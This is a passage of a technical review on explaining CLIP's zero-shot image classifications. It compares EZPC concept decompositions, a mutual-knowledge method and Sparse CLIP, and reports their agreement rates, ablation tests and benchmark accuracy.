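The columns of the matrix $A$ are the concept directions. Each term belongs to one concept, and the terms sum exactly to the score, so the explanation is faithful to EZPC's prediction by construction.

CLIP, however, uses $\hat v^\top u_k$, without the matrix $AA^\top$ in the middle. Suppose the concepts are "metal" and "coins", both with the direction (1, 0), and "puppy", with the direction (0.8, 0.6). For the photograph of the dog, the concept scores are 1.92 for "dog" and 1.97 for "piggy bank". EZPC would therefore choose "piggy bank" although CLIP chooses "dog", because EZPC counts the direction shared by "metal" and "coins" twice.

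Training corrects most such errors. It starts with the text vectors of the concept phrases and adjusts them so that the class probabilities match CLIP's, with a penalty for moving them too far from their starting values. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was close to zero without this training. After training, EZPC using CLIP's ResNet-50 agreed with CLIP's top choice on 92.9 percent of ImageNet-100 images but only 72.4 percent of full ImageNet images. For more than a quarter of the full dataset, EZPC would therefore explain a prediction that CLIP did not make.

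The adjustment also weakens the link between each direction and its label. The average cosine similarity between a learned direction and its original phrase was 0.65, compared with 0.69 between two different original phrases. On average, then, a learned direction was no closer to its own phrase than two different phrases were to each other. The directions still retrieved sensible images, such as pictures of birds for "large wings", but some explanations included things that were not in the picture, such as a hammock for a photograph of the sea.

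To test whether the concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest terms from the score. The predicted class changed for 16.9 percent of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4 percent when they removed ten random terms. The test shows only which terms matter to EZPC, because it removes them from EZPC's sum and changes nothing inside CLIP, though Ozdemir and colleagues take the result as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts. A short list of concepts is also usually incomplete, since 83.1 percent of predictions stayed the same without the ten largest terms.

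An older method looks for concepts that the image encoder and the text encoder share. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) divides the main object in an image into parts and uses CLIP to match each part with a short description. It then finds the descriptions whose text vectors are closest to that of the predicted class name. The explanation is the set of descriptions found in both steps, which for a picture of a cello included a sound hole and stretched strings.

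Across 13 CLIP models, a measure of the overlap between the lists generally rose with ImageNet accuracy within each type of architecture. This supports using the method to compare models. It is less useful for explaining a single prediction, because the overlap doesn't split the class score into contributions and so can't show how much the sound hole favoured "cello" over "violin". The list for the class name is also the same for every picture that CLIP classifies as a cello.

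These methods therefore explain different things. EZPC explains a second classifier that usually agrees with CLIP, and the mutual-knowledge method describes what CLIP's encoders associate with the image and the class. The neuron split breaks down CLIP's own image vector, but only with attention held fixed. Concepts may be more useful for checking whether an answer seems sensible, because people can read them, but finding the cause of a mistake inside CLIP would require tracing them back to its neurons and heads.

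### Training CLIP for sparse outputs

Another approach is to train a model whose output is easier to explain. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) changed CLIP's last step by widening the output 72-fold, from 768 to 55,296 coordinates, and adding a ReLU so that no coordinate could be negative. Training still used CLIP's contrastive loss. On average, 0.66 percent of the coordinates were active, or about 365 per input.

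The similarity between an image and a text is then a sum over the features that are active in both:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\sum_j f_j(I)\,g_j(t)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

Here $f_j$ and $g_j$ are the values of feature $j$ for the image and the text. No term can be negative, so no feature can lower a class's score. But a feature reduces the winning class's margin over a rival if it is more active for the rival's name. Unlike EZPC's concepts, these terms make up the score that the model uses.

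The results challenge the common view that sparsity during training makes a model less accurate. Qin and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 with and without the changes and obtained these scores:

| Test | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Average of six fine-grained classification tests | 80.4 | 81.0 |
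| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 |

The sparse model is slightly worse on ImageNet, slightly better on average in classification, and consistently worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suggest that it matches captions less well because it concentrates on an image's main subject, while captions often mention several subjects. The wider output adds 14 percent to the image encoder's parameters, so sparsity may not be the reason for the gains.

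Many features respond to the same concept in pictures and in words, so researchers can name them by the words that activate them most. For example, one feature responds to dogs in photographs, logos and printed text. Other features respond to more than one concept, such as one that responds to both dog roses and rose hips. Qin and colleagues caution that findings about their models do not apply directly to existing CLIP models.

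The new output step makes the class score easier to read but harder to divide among the neurons. Their contributions add up to the input of the last ReLU but not to its output, so they interact there, as they do in CLIP's ResNets.
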